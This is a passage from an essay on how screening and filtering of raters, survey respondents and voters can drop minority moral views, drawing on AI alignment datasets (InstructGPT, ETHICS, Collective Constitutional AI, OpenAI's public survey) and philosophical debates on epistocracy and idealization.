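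Ouyang and colleagues screened raters for practical reasons. Customers' prompts covered a wide range of tasks and were sometimes controversial, so the researchers wanted raters who could recognise harmful replies and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. A person who does not recognise a slur cannot give useful answers about it. Whether a text could upset someone is also partly a factual question, so a candidate could flag it correctly without finding it offensive. But the researchers scored candidates against their own labels, and a Catholic candidate may know better than they do whether a joke about the Virgin Mary could upset someone.

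OpenAI asked about cultural groups to broaden the team. It could not legally hire people for their demographic traits, so it instead asked candidates what they could recognise. This is the only one of the four criteria that could favor a candidate for knowing something the researchers did not.

### Who passed

Nineteen of the raters answered an anonymous survey about themselves. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. The published results do not cover religion or politics. OpenAI also did not publish the number of applicants or any group's pass rate, so readers cannot tell whether the screening favored educated applicants or whether most people who apply for such work are educated.

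Recruitment can greatly change the make-up of a team. In Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier group of OpenAI raters was more likely to be white and American. The researchers wrote that raters should include people affected by the system on tasks where people might disagree.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired raters from the same two companies without screening them. These raters compared the finished systems but did not produce training data. Like the screened raters, they strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the older system it was built on. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters, so the screening does not seem to have made the team unusually uniform.

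This is reassuring about ordinary tasks, such as summarizing an article or suggesting baby names. It is much weaker evidence about moral disagreement, because only about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model called for a moral judgment and about 7% involved sensitive content. Two groups of raters could disagree about most of those prompts and still have similar preferences overall.

OpenAI has since disclosed less about its raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data, found no further information on the raters for GPT-4 and follow-up work.

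### A dataset of agreed answers

A developer can also keep all the raters and remove the questions they disagree on. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) did this for ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that tests whether AI systems can predict widely shared moral judgments. In one example, a system must decide whether someone can reasonably refuse to walk a neighbour's dog because it had a walk half an hour ago.

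Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote most of the examples, and others relabelled them. Hendrycks and colleagues kept an example about justice, duties or everyday morality if at least four of five workers agreed. All three workers had to agree on examples about character traits, and a majority of seven had to confirm rankings of how pleasant situations were.

The researchers took longer stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them were for the same verdict. They did not publish the share of examples they dropped under any of these rules, and they did not save the raw data, so other researchers cannot calculate it.

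The four-in-five rule does not reliably remove disputed questions. Suppose one person in five sincerely disagrees with the majority about a scenario. If the researchers choose five workers at random and keep the scenario only when at least four agree, they will keep it about 74% of the time, almost always with the majority's label. Even when people split evenly, the researchers will keep it 37.5% of the time, with a random label. A scenario about consulting an astrologer would probably enter the dataset as "not wrong", with no sign that devout Catholics might object.

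The Reddit rule gives dissenters more power, but only to remove a story, which happens if more than 5% of the votes go against the majority's verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues separately collected about 1,000 contentious stories, each with between 40% and 60% of the votes on each side. Stories on which between 5% and 40% of voters dissented therefore appear in neither collection, although many minority moral views have that level of support.

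The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and the death penalty, and removed stories that were highly political or sexual. This was reasonable because a test needs answers that can be marked right or wrong, and they warn against using ETHICS for moral dilemmas or where people disagree significantly. The risk is that people will treat success on the test as evidence that a system understands human values in general. Three systems trained on the dataset were poor at telling contentious stories from clear ones, scoring between 56% and 69% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

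English-speaking workers in India later relabelled short examples from the test. Their majority answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the differences arose from idioms and misunderstandings. But workers in the United States, Canada and Britain had already agreed on these examples, so the result does not show how often Indian workers would have agreed with them about the examples the researchers dropped. Taking the majority answer of ten Indian workers also hides any disagreement among the ten.

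### A constitution from the public

Other developers have asked the public which principles an AI system should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its systems partly with a "constitution", a list of instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI system uses these instructions to judge which of two replies is better. The project replaced Anthropic's list with one based on input from 1,002 American adults.

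A survey company recruited a sample that was representative in age, gender, income and geography. It could not balance the sample by race, and the researchers do not list education, religion or politics among the traits they balanced. To take part, people had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the previous month and read news about it in the previous four months. In pilot studies without this screen, the researchers had received more spam, and many participants had not understood the subject.

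Huang and colleagues thought the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But a person can hear of ChatGPT without reading about or discussing it, so fewer than 58% may have qualified. Pass rates by group are unpublished. Balancing the sample by age would not bring back the views of older people who ignore AI or refuse to use it.

The researchers offered 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" and could then add their own statements. They wrote 1,127. The researchers kept 275 of these, about a quarter, for the analysis, and removed duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant proposals, hateful or offensive statements, and statements too badly worded to understand.

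Most of these removals may have been harmless, since deleting a duplicate loses nothing if one copy stays. But the paper does not give the number of statements removed for each reason. The rule against bad wording could affect less educated people more, though the researchers rewrote statements where possible. Deciding what counts as offensive requires a moral judgment, and the researchers made it themselves.

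They then sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. Figures in the paper show 708 people in Group A and 386 in Group B, which is 92 more than the reported number of participants. Each statement received a score for group-aware consensus:

score = share of Group A who agree × share of Group B who agree

The researchers wanted the same number of distinct ideas as Anthropic's constitution contained, which was 95. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, which produced a cutoff of 0.723. The table shows this cutoff applied to invented votes.

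| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of each group objects | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Yes |
| Group A supports it, Group B is split | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | No |
| Group A supports it, Group B rejects it | 100% | 0% | 0 | No |
| Just over half of each group agrees | 55% | 55% | 0.30 | No |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but it is stricter than that, because Group A was nearly two thirds of the participants and could not pass anything without Group B. However, the rule protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. The objectors in the top row might all be devout members of the same religion, and the statement would still pass. If the software had put them in a separate third group, the share of that group agreeing would have been zero, and so would the score.

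A small minority also leaves few votes to analyse. The published totals work out to about 38 votes per participant, so a religious group with 50 members would have cast only about seven votes on each of the 275 statements.

The rule lets a large group block a principle it rejects, but it gives no group a way to add one that others reject. It excluded both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. It also excluded the proposal that AI "should be an ordained minister". A system still has to respond when a user asks about a dispute, even if leaving out both sides seems fair. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

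The researchers report that opinion was not very polarized, and see this as a sign of common ground. They may be right, but they measured polarization after removing three quarters of the statements, among people who had passed the screen. Many of the remaining principles were also very general, and people who disagree about abortion can agree that an AI system should be fair. The researchers chose not to compare demographic groups, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for any of them.

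### OpenAI's public survey

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge replies to sensitive prompts so that it could compare their preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out how its systems should behave. About a third lived in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria it does not specify introduced selection bias, but it does not give pass rates.

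OpenAI chose the prompts. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 of them and ranked four replies to each. An AI system, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI did not remove participants who disagreed, so the comparison was not an agreement check.

The average could hide a minority with very different views. If nine in ten participants agreed with the rankings 85% of the time and the tenth agreed only 35% of the time, the average would still be 80%. OpenAI also notes that its ranking system was trained on earlier data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Model Spec.

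Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for changes that would bring the Model Spec closer to participants' views, focusing on preferences they shared. In one method, an AI system proposed changes and selected those that increased agreement with participants' rankings. This method can drop a minority view without excluding any participants, because a change that only one in ten participants likes and the rest dislike lowers overall agreement.

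OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposed changes, considering safety, practical limits and risks such as mass political manipulation. They adopted some, deferred others and rejected some on principle. The review was reasonable because participants had judged individual replies without weighing such wider effects. But it also allowed the company to overrule a preference even when most participants shared it. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

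OpenAI says that participants' disagreements matter and that it wants to study them further. It has released the data, so others can look for minority views that the summary leaves out. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. For that purpose, the people who could not take part matter as much as those who did.

### Shared background, shared views and a shared standard

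Critics sometimes say that moral judgment data reflect the people who design AI systems. This could mean that raters share the designers' background, that they share the designers' views, or that the designers chose raters using their own judgments as the standard. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

The claim about background does not fit InstructGPT well. OpenAI is an American company, but more than four in ten of the raters who answered the survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Like the raters, OpenAI's researchers may have been young and educated, but the paper gives no demographic data on them. The participants in the two public consultations were even more varied than the raters.

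There is little direct evidence on whether raters share developers' views. OpenAI did not publish its raters' moral or political opinions. Their high agreement with the researchers' labels suggests that they shared some views, but applicants for paid work can also learn or guess what an employer wants, much as students could score higher on the Defining Issues Test by answering as a radical would. The public constitution shared only about half its ideas with Anthropic's own and put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, so the filters did not simply reproduce the company's outlook.

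InstructGPT is a well-documented case of selection by the designers' standard, because researchers compared candidates' answers with their own. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the system to their own preferences as well as the raters'. They also wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, so a rater with a different background and different private views could still produce the answers the researchers wanted. The public consultations did not select people this way, but researchers still chose the starting statements or prompts and decided what to remove.

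### Whose opinions the systems express

Several studies have found that AI systems reflect some groups' opinions better than others'. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared systems' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. They found that some systems trained on human feedback leaned left, and that the systems tested reflected the views of people over 65 poorly. *RLHF Deciphered* cites later work by Durmus and colleagues as evidence that systems in use were closer to the views of Western audiences.

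The selection of raters is only one possible cause of this pattern. A system first learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, where older people may write less. Its answers then depend on the prompts used in training, the instructions raters receive, and the training method. InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who initially came from a waitlist that began with the company's employees and their contacts. Any of these factors could produce a political lean even if OpenAI had hired every applicant.

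In a more controlled comparison, Huang and colleagues trained one system with the public constitution and another with Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The system trained with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and it explained why the moon landings were real when the other system declined to answer. But the two systems did not differ measurably in which political groups they reflected best. The system with the public constitution matched every group's opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less well, probably because it refused to give an opinion more often.

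This result suggests that the constitution was not the main source of any political lean, at least as this test measured it. It cannot rule out an effect from rater selection, because both systems learned from the same human feedback about helpfulness, and a choice of raters that biased this feedback would have biased both systems.

To isolate the effect of screening, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical systems, one on rankings by screened raters and one on rankings by unscreened raters, and compare their answers to moral and political questions. OpenAI hired both kinds of rater for InstructGPT, but it used the unscreened ones only to evaluate the finished systems.

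## Competence tests for voters and the demographic objection

Candidates who scored well on OpenAI's screening tests gained influence over how its system behaves. Political philosophers have long debated a similar arrangement for countries, called epistocracy, in which citizens who do well on some measure of competence have more votes than others or are the only ones who can vote. Some critics object to it even if the test is fair, because the people who pass will not resemble the people they govern.

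### Estlund's argument

John Stuart Mill proposed in the nineteenth century that everyone should have at least one vote and that educated people should have more. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), David Estlund treats this as the most formidable version of the idea. He accepts that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely than a poorly educated one, other things being equal. But he denies that when only some people are well educated, giving them extra votes would necessarily lead to wiser rule. Unlike educating everyone, giving educated people extra votes changes the makeup of the electorate.

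His case against the extra votes, which he calls the demographic objection, has three premises:

1. Educated people are not a random sample of the population.
2. They may disproportionately share features that make them worse judges, including features that nobody has identified.
3. Those features may do more harm than their education does good.

For example, the people who seek education might be more racist than others and remain so afterwards, which could cancel out the benefit of what they learned. Estlund thinks this kind of reasoning is among the best grounds for rejecting the literacy tests that once kept poor Black citizens in the American South from voting.

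A supporter of epistocracy could try to correct the sample by giving extra votes only to a subset of educated people that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund imagines a doubter who points out that the subset may still have the wrong mix of religions. The supporter can measure and correct that, and do the same for sexual orientation. But the doubter may then suspect that the subset contains too many racists, which nobody can realistically measure. Or she may suspect only that some harmful trait she can't name is more common among educated people. In Estlund's example, educated people might be more sexually frustrated without anyone knowing it, and so govern with an irrational puritanism.

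Estlund does not claim that any of these suspicions is true. He relies on the principle that a ruling arrangement must be justifiable to the people under it in terms that none of them could reasonably reject. If people can reasonably suspect a hidden bias, the claim that the educated would rule better fails this requirement, even if others can reasonably believe the claim. In a 2008 book, he added that equal voting is the default, because unequal votes put some people under the rule of others and so need a justification that equal votes do not.

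Estlund uses the same reasoning to reject some arguments on behalf of excluded groups, such as the claim that victims of injustice know best what justice requires, or that rural voters have a valuable perspective. He argues that a person can reasonably suspect these groups of hidden failings too.

### Brennan's replies

Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, divides the objection into two complaints in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018). One is that unequal representation of demographic groups is unfair in itself. The other is that it will lead to bad results by helping already advantaged groups and harming the rest.

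In a later summary, *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan responds to the complaint of unfairness by noting that advantaged citizens already vote at higher rates, even in countries where voting is compulsory. If a skewed electorate is unjust in itself, he argues, then so is every modern democracy. He then ranks eight systems by how much extra influence they give advantaged voters, from least to most. Two forms of epistocracy rank better than democracy. One is a lottery that picks a random group of citizens and trains them before they vote, and the other is a statistical estimate of what the public would want if it were well informed. The systems that work most like a filter rank worst, with extra votes for the competent seventh and voting restricted to the competent last.

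A researcher could make a similar point about surveys, since unfiltered samples also under-represent some groups, but a filter can make the shortage worse.

Brennan mainly answers the complaint about bad results by arguing that voters are not, on average, selfish. An electorate with too many rich people would not necessarily favor the rich if rich people vote for what they think is good for the country. This addresses only the bias that comes from selfishness. Estlund had already assumed for the sake of argument that everyone acts with good will, and people of good will can still be ignorant or prejudiced.

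Brennan also responds to the principle behind Estlund's argument. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he grants that epistocracy seems to violate such a requirement, but argues that universal suffrage is more unjust because citizens have a right that anyone with political power over them be competent and use that power competently.

### When competence helps but competent people do no better

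Ingham and Wiens (2021) give a more general version of the objection in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*. They distinguish the claim that competence raises a person's chance of voting correctly, meaning for the better option, from the claim that competent people are more likely than others to vote correctly. The first claim does not imply the second.

They compare this with statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe the drugs to people already at high risk. Similarly, whatever leads some people to become competent may also affect their votes in other ways. For example, most people have little reason to learn about the candidates' policies, since one vote almost never decides an election, but committed partisans enjoy collecting facts that support their side. A test on those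 policies would therefore select partisans, who may be worse at weighing evidence.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose competence raises anyone's chance of voting correctly by 10 percentage points, from a starting point of 60%, and partisanship lowers it by 30 points. If 60% of competent people are partisans, their average chance is 70 − (0.6 × 30) = 52%. If 20% of other people are partisans, theirs is 60 − (0.2 × 30) = 54%. Everyone would benefit from becoming more competent, yet the competent people do slightly worse. In general, selecting for competence backfires when:

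harm done by the other trait × difference in how common the trait is > benefit of competence

Here the left side is 30 × 0.4 = 12 points and the right side is 10.

The other trait does not have to be a failing. In another of Ingham and Wiens's examples, one party has a history of encouraging racial division, a racial minority distrusts it for good reason, and the other party happens to be better in this election. If the minority has had less access to education, the people who fail the test will vote correctly more often than those who pass, even though nobody who passed is prejudiced or selfish. Brennan's point about unselfish voters does not answer this case.

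Ingham and Wiens state two conditions that must both hold for a way of choosing decision-makers to be open to this objection:

- **(a)** Competence is not spread as good as randomly through the population, so it is systematically correlated with other attributes.
- **(b)** Those attributes plausibly affect people's decisions in a way that counteracts or neutralizes the benefit of competence.

These conditions explain why it is sensible to let engineers choose between two bridge designs. Engineers differ from other people in many ways, so (a) holds, but few of those differences would lead them to pick the worse bridge, so (b) does not.

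Condition (a) fails for a version of the lottery proposed by Claudio López-Guerra, which trains a random group of citizens and then lets all of them vote. If everyone chosen takes part, the voters differ from the public only in being better informed. Brennan's version adds a test at the end and bars anyone who fails from voting. Ingham and Wiens argue that the test brings the problem back, because partisans or people from certain professions may find it easier to pass.

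Their conclusion is more modest than the objection as Brennan describes it, and they hold it more firmly than Estlund holds his. They claim that nobody has a good reason to expect better decisions from competent voters, and that without such a reason epistocracy is not worth serious consideration. They do not claim that epistocracy would produce worse decisions than democracy, or that their argument supports universal suffrage. Brennan could reply that a right to competent rulers does not depend on results alone, but he would then be defending epistocracy without its most attractive promise, which is better decisions.

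### From votes to moral evidence

A person dropped from a psychology study loses no political power, so the complaint about unfair power mostly doesn't apply to surveys that only describe what people think. It does apply when the answers help decide something, such as which medical treatments a health service will fund, or when a government consults the survey because the public's preferences deserve weight in a democracy. The latter was one of the two reasons Savulescu and colleagues gave for using such data.

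Estlund's requirement of reasonable acceptance applies to ruling arrangements, so a researcher who only describes opinion need not meet it. For that researcher, a vague suspicion that the people who passed a check share some unknown bias is a reason for caution but no longer enough to reject the filter. Estlund also gives equal voting the benefit of the doubt, but that benefit does not extend to raw survey data, because deleting answers clicked at random does not put anyone under another person's rule.

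His first premise applies unchanged to surveys. People who pass attention checks, reflection tests and the checks in the Defining Issues Test often differ in age from people who fail, or are more educated.

How the other two premises apply depends on what the researcher wants to know. If she wants to describe a population's moral views, any trait that is more common among the people who passed and affects their answers will distort the description, even if it makes them better judges. Condition (b) is therefore too narrow for this purpose. However, the researcher can test for some hidden biases that Estlund's doubter could only suspect. If she has kept the answers of people who failed, she can compare them with the answers of people who passed, even if she doesn't know which trait is responsible for a difference. A difference could still come from carelessness.

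If she wants evidence about what is morally right, condition (b) applies as Ingham and Wiens wrote it and is very hard to test. In the interviews by Haidt and his colleagues, students at elite universities were unusual in tolerating offensive acts that harmed nobody. Their education may have freed them from a prejudice or taught them to ignore something important. We can check an engineer's judgment by whether the bridge stands, but no comparable event shows which group was right about the flag. Rawls's rule against choosing judges by their verdicts does not solve this problem, since a test that doesn't use verdicts can still select people with the same blind spot.

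López-Guerra's lottery suggests a way to avoid the problem. Researchers can draw a random sample, give everyone the relevant facts and time to think, and keep all the answers. This raises respondents' competence without excluding the less competent. The method is expensive, people who find the material hard may drop out, and whoever writes the briefing can slant it. It also can't be applied to answers already collected.

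### Estimating informed opinion

Political scientists have developed a statistical method for such data that estimates what each person would think if they were better informed. These estimates are called enlightened preferences. Larry Bartels, Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens are among the method's best-known users. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of people's interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". She includes in that information what they would learn by living with the consequences of each choice. In practice, researchers usually measure how informed people are with a short quiz about politics.

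Suppose a survey asks whether people approve of some practice and also gives them a quiz. Let K be a person's quiz score, from 0 for no correct answers to 1 for a perfect score, and let G be 1 for members of a minority and 0 for everyone else. The researcher fits this equation to the answers:

chance of approving = b₀ + b₁K + b₂G + b₃(K × G)

The number b₁ is the difference in approval between fully informed and uninformed members of the majority. In the minority, this difference is b₁ + b₃. The last term, an interaction, allows knowledge to change opinion by different amounts in the two groups. Real studies include many traits, such as age, income and religion, each with its own interaction. For yes-or-no questions, researchers often put the logarithm of the odds of approval on the left-hand side, which keeps the predicted chances between 0 and 1.

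Having fitted the equation, the researcher sets K to 1 for everyone, leaves G and any other traits as they are, and averages the predictions. Imagine 1,000 respondents who all score either 0 or 1:

| | Respondents | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, uninformed | 400 | 30% |
| Majority, informed | 400 | 20% |
| Minority, uninformed | 150 | 80% |
| Minority, informed | 50 | 60% |

These figures give b₀ = 0.3, b₁ = −0.1, b₂ = 0.5 and b₃ = −0.1. In the raw data, 35% approve. A filter that dropped everyone who failed the quiz would lower this to 24.4%, partly because the minority's share would fall from 20% to 11%. The enlightened estimate keeps the minority's share at 20%, which gives (0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 28%.

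In a 1996 paper, Bartels applied the method to six American presidential elections. He estimated that incumbent presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and that Democratic candidates did almost two points better. Uninformed voters' mistakes had only partly cancelled out.

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, used the method on policy questions from American election surveys in 1988 and 1992. He found that low and unevenly distributed knowledge often causes surveys to misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, which supports some correction.

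The corrected opinions can look odd, however. In *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes a review of Althaus's work by the political scientist Robert Erikson. Erikson noted that Althaus's fully informed public was more supportive of free markets and more opposed to government services, but also more supportive of taxation. Someone who wants to reduce a deficit, for example, could hold all three views, but Erikson was not convinced by the results.

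### What happens to the uninformed answers

Estimating enlightened preferences keeps everyone in the sample but may discard some people's opinions. In the example above, a researcher could have reached the same 28% by dropping everyone who failed the quiz and reweighting the rest to restore the minority's share. The 150 uninformed members of the minority affect the result only by counting toward that share. Their 80% approval has no effect, and the estimate would still be 28% if all or none of them had approved. The method can therefore hide the loss of views in the same way as reweighting.

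With graded quiz scores, the least informed people's answers do affect the result, but they can push it in the opposite direction. Suppose a group's scores are spread evenly over 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the researcher fits a straight line. The line's prediction for a perfect score is a weighted sum of approval at the five levels, with weights of −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If approval rose by 10 points among the lowest scorers and stayed the same among everyone else, the estimate of informed approval would fall by two points, because the extra approval counts in the equation as evidence that ignorance causes approval.

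The method assumes that uninformed members of a group would come to think like its informed members. In the example, informed members of the minority might approve less because of something they learned, or because less devout members are more likely to follow politics. In the second case, teaching the other 150 might reduce their approval only from 80% to 75%. Approval in a fully informed minority would then be about 71%, not 60%, and overall approval would be about 30%.

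Adding a measure of devoutness to the equation would help only if the researcher thought of it and the survey had included a question about it. Ingham and Wiens make this point against Brennan's proposal to govern by enlightened preferences. Even among people who are alike in every trait the survey measured, some do well on the quiz and others do not. The reason could be ambition, personality or a preference for facts that confirm their prejudices, and any of these might also affect their opinions.

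The method also depends on what the quiz covers. Knowing how disabled people rate their own lives might improve a person's judgment about whether to rescue disabled or non-disabled people first, but knowing which party controls the legislature is unlikely to. In a 2001 paper, Gilens gave specific facts, such as that crime was falling, to randomly chosen respondents, so those who received a fact were no more ambitious or partisan than those who did not. The facts changed people's views on policy, an effect that scores on a general knowledge quiz did not capture well. The effect was largest among people who already knew a lot about politics, which is a reason to doubt that uninformed people would respond to the same facts as informed people do.

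## Telling noise from dissent: the cases compared

When informed people answer a question differently from uninformed people, knowledge may have changed their minds, or the two groups may already have differed in other ways. Every filter leaves a similar doubt, because the answers it removes could be noise or dissent. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which people who build AI datasets could not tell minority opinions from noise. The table shows how far the evidence in each of the seven cases separates noise from dissent.

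| | What the filter measures | Whom it removes | Does removal depend on moral views? | Did the result change? | Exclusions by group published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley study | Recall of the story, confusion, familiarity | Four in five people, for different reasons in different regions | Partly: familiar people outside the West reacted differently | Main finding no, interaction yes | By cluster only |
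| Opinion surveys | Following instructions, avoiding contradictions | Less educated people, often the young | Not shown, though those who failed had weaker opinions | Yes, for better on some questions and worse on others | By age, education and race |
| Health and nature valuation | Fit with economic theory | Older, less educated and less healthy people, and those who refuse to trade or pay | Yes, for refusals | Yes, in some studies | In some studies |
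| Reflection tests | Arithmetic, or preference for certain moral reasons | Less educated people, and strict believers in some samples | Yes, by design in one test | Calculated, not observed | By education, for one test's own checks |
| Agreement checks on AI raters | Match with other raters | Raters with unusual answers | Yes, by design | Yes, raters looked more united | Partly, and not by religion |
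| Screening by AI developers | Match with researchers' labels | Unknown | Yes, by design | Unknown | No |
| Competence tests for voters | Education or political knowledge | Less educated citizens | Indirect evidence only | Estimated only | None to publish for current proposals |

Researchers have published most about the filters furthest from moral content. They have reported how Californian voters of different ages and races did on attention checks, but OpenAI, which scored candidates on how they judged sensitive text, published no pass rates. Among these studies, only the one on two Minnesota congregations gives a pass rate for each religious group, about 57% in both.

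### Four conditions for a silent replacement

A filter can replace a population's views without anyone noticing under four conditions:

1. Pass rates differ between groups.
2. Within a group, passing depends on the view a person holds.
3. The final report shows only the people who passed, or reweights them to match the population.
4. The people who set the standard, or on whom researchers tested it, resemble the people who pass.

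A filter can shift the overall result if some groups pass more often than others, or if passing depends on people's views. Reporting results only for those who passed hides the shift. Its direction depends partly on who set the standard, since a test that suits its designers will tend to move the result towards people like them.

The evidence that pass rates differ between groups is strongest for education. Less educated people more often fail attention checks, drop out of health value sets and score low on the Defining Issues Test. In the trolley study, different rules caused uneven losses that nearly cancelled out.

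Passing a filter most clearly depends on a person's view in health and environmental valuation. An economist who drops people for refusing to trade life-years or to price a wetland removes them because of their view. Agreement checks also select people by their views by design, as would a cutoff on the Defining Issues Test, which scores people by the principles they rank highest. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The trolley study does not show whether people who failed its attention check held different views. The weak opinions of Californians who failed could reflect carelessness or real indifference. For voters, estimates of enlightened preferences suggest that informed and uninformed members of a group disagree, but those estimates have the problems already described.

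Bago and colleagues published their trolley results with and without exclusions, so readers can see what the exclusions changed. The first Californian survey stopped people who failed its checks and replaced them with others of the same age and education, which hid the exclusions. The ETHICS team did not save its raw data, so the disputed examples it dropped cannot be recovered.

In at least two cases, the standard came from people like those who pass it. OpenAI's researchers scored candidates against labels they had written themselves. The Defining Issues Test's designers treated higher scores among educated people as their main evidence that it worked. This complaint applies much less to an instruction to select "Disagree Strongly", since people only need to be able to read the language and be willing to comply.

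Health valuation comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Its filters remove some groups more than others and some people for their views. Many value sets are based only on the respondents who remain, and the standard comes from economists' own theory of rational choice. OpenAI's screening might be as bad or quite harmless, but the company has not published the numbers needed to tell.

### Does the filter find the answer or define it?

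These conditions show when a filter changes the result, but a change can be an improvement. Some philosophical theories hold that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she were better informed. In *Why idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why these theories appeal to her informed wants instead of her actual ones. His question helps to tell which changes are improvements.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument, which begins with the example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to change her watch's battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to repair. So anyone who improves a procedure seems to assume that a right answer exists independently of it. But in the theories Enoch criticized, a person's informed wants create the right answer,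 so those theories cannot justify idealizing in this way.

They could reply that informed wants give more plausible results. Enoch thought this reply was not enough, because a theorist could build many different theories to fit the results she already believes.

Some filters are repairs in Enoch's sense. A respondent has a view about the trolley problem even if she clicks the wrong button, so removing misclicks brings the data closer to a fact that does not depend on the filter. Other filters create the answer they are supposed to find. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that methods that treat disagreement as noise assume every item has a single true label. That assumption is reasonable for fractures on an X-ray. But if people disagree about whether a joke is offensive because they have different values, the software's "true" label is only the view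 of the people whose answers counted most.

Defining the answer can be legitimate if the researcher says so openly. Fleisig and colleagues describe a distinction between asking raters for their own opinions and asking them to apply strict guidelines. A company may decide which jokes its chatbot should avoid and drop raters who ignore the guidelines. The remaining labels then reflect the company's policy, and presenting them as what the public finds offensive would be misleading. Enoch made a similar allowance for theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary understanding of value.

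Sobel defends idealization with the example of an ice cream tasting. The organizers might have tasters cleanse their palates between flavors, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They could do all this double-blind, without knowing which flavor anyone prefers. The procedure doesn't depend on an independent fact about which flavor is best, because it is meant to let each taster find out what the flavors are really like. Enoch disputes this defense in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

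On either account, a researcher should not choose a filter by looking at the answers it produces. The hay fever researchers did this when they removed everyone with a health value below 0.3. The tasting also differs from most filters in a way that matters for minorities, because the organizers improve the conditions for every taster and do not send home those with a poor palate. A survey can follow their example by explaining each case and letting people reread it, rather than discarding people who were confused.

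The analogy is limited because Sobel defends idealization only as an account of what is good for a person, where her own reaction plausibly has special authority. Moral judgments also concern other people, and someone can understand exactly what an act would do to those people and still make a poor judgment about it.

### Whose way of reasoning counts

Even a filter that aims at an independent fact can be unfair if its designers mistake their own way of reasoning for good reasoning in general. The philosophers Alison Jaggar and Theresa Tobin argue in *Situating Moral Justification* (2013) that Jürgen Habermas makes this mistake in his discourse ethics. Habermas held that a moral claim is justified if everyone affected would agree to it after free and equal argument. He required participants to state their reasons in a form that could apply to everyone, whatever their culture.

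Jaggar and Tobin argue that a method of moral reasoning has authority in a dispute only if it meets four requirements. The people involved must find it plausible that the method leads to justified conclusions. They must be able to take part in it. Nobody may use it to exploit power or another person's vulnerability. And it must recommend only actions that are realistically possible for everyone. On their account, people can exploit power without meaning to, for example by insisting on a style of argument in which others are unskilled, or on a vocabulary that does not fit others' moral concepts.

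Under Habermas's rules, they say, people who keep citing religious values become at best informants, whose statements others translate and assess. At worst they become objects of concern, with a stake in the decision but no voice in it. Survey respondents are informants from the start, since researchers interpret their answers, and a filter can reduce them to objects of concern. A believer who fails a reflection test still has to live under any policy based on the survey, but her answers no longer affect it.

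Jaggar and Tobin (2024), in *Can Intuitions Justify Moral Claims?*, examine three standards that philosophers use to decide which intuitions to trust. The first is self-evidence, but they object that people with strong confidence in their own sense of right and wrong tend to come from more privileged classes. The second is consistency, which cannot identify the trustworthy intuitions by itself, because paranoid people and cult members often tell consistent stories. The third is expertise, where they mention Hastings Rashdall, a distinguished Oxford philosopher who thought that probably nobody would hesitate to sacrifice the well-being of countless Chinese and Black people so that a much smaller number of white men could live a higher life. Rashdall would presumably have passed any attention check, reflection test or education requirement used to filter moral judgments.

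*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on AI raters, makes the related claim that developers can reach high agreement scores only by eliminating raters or labels that diverge from the rest. This is an overstatement because clearer instructions can also raise agreement, but removing dissenters is often easier.

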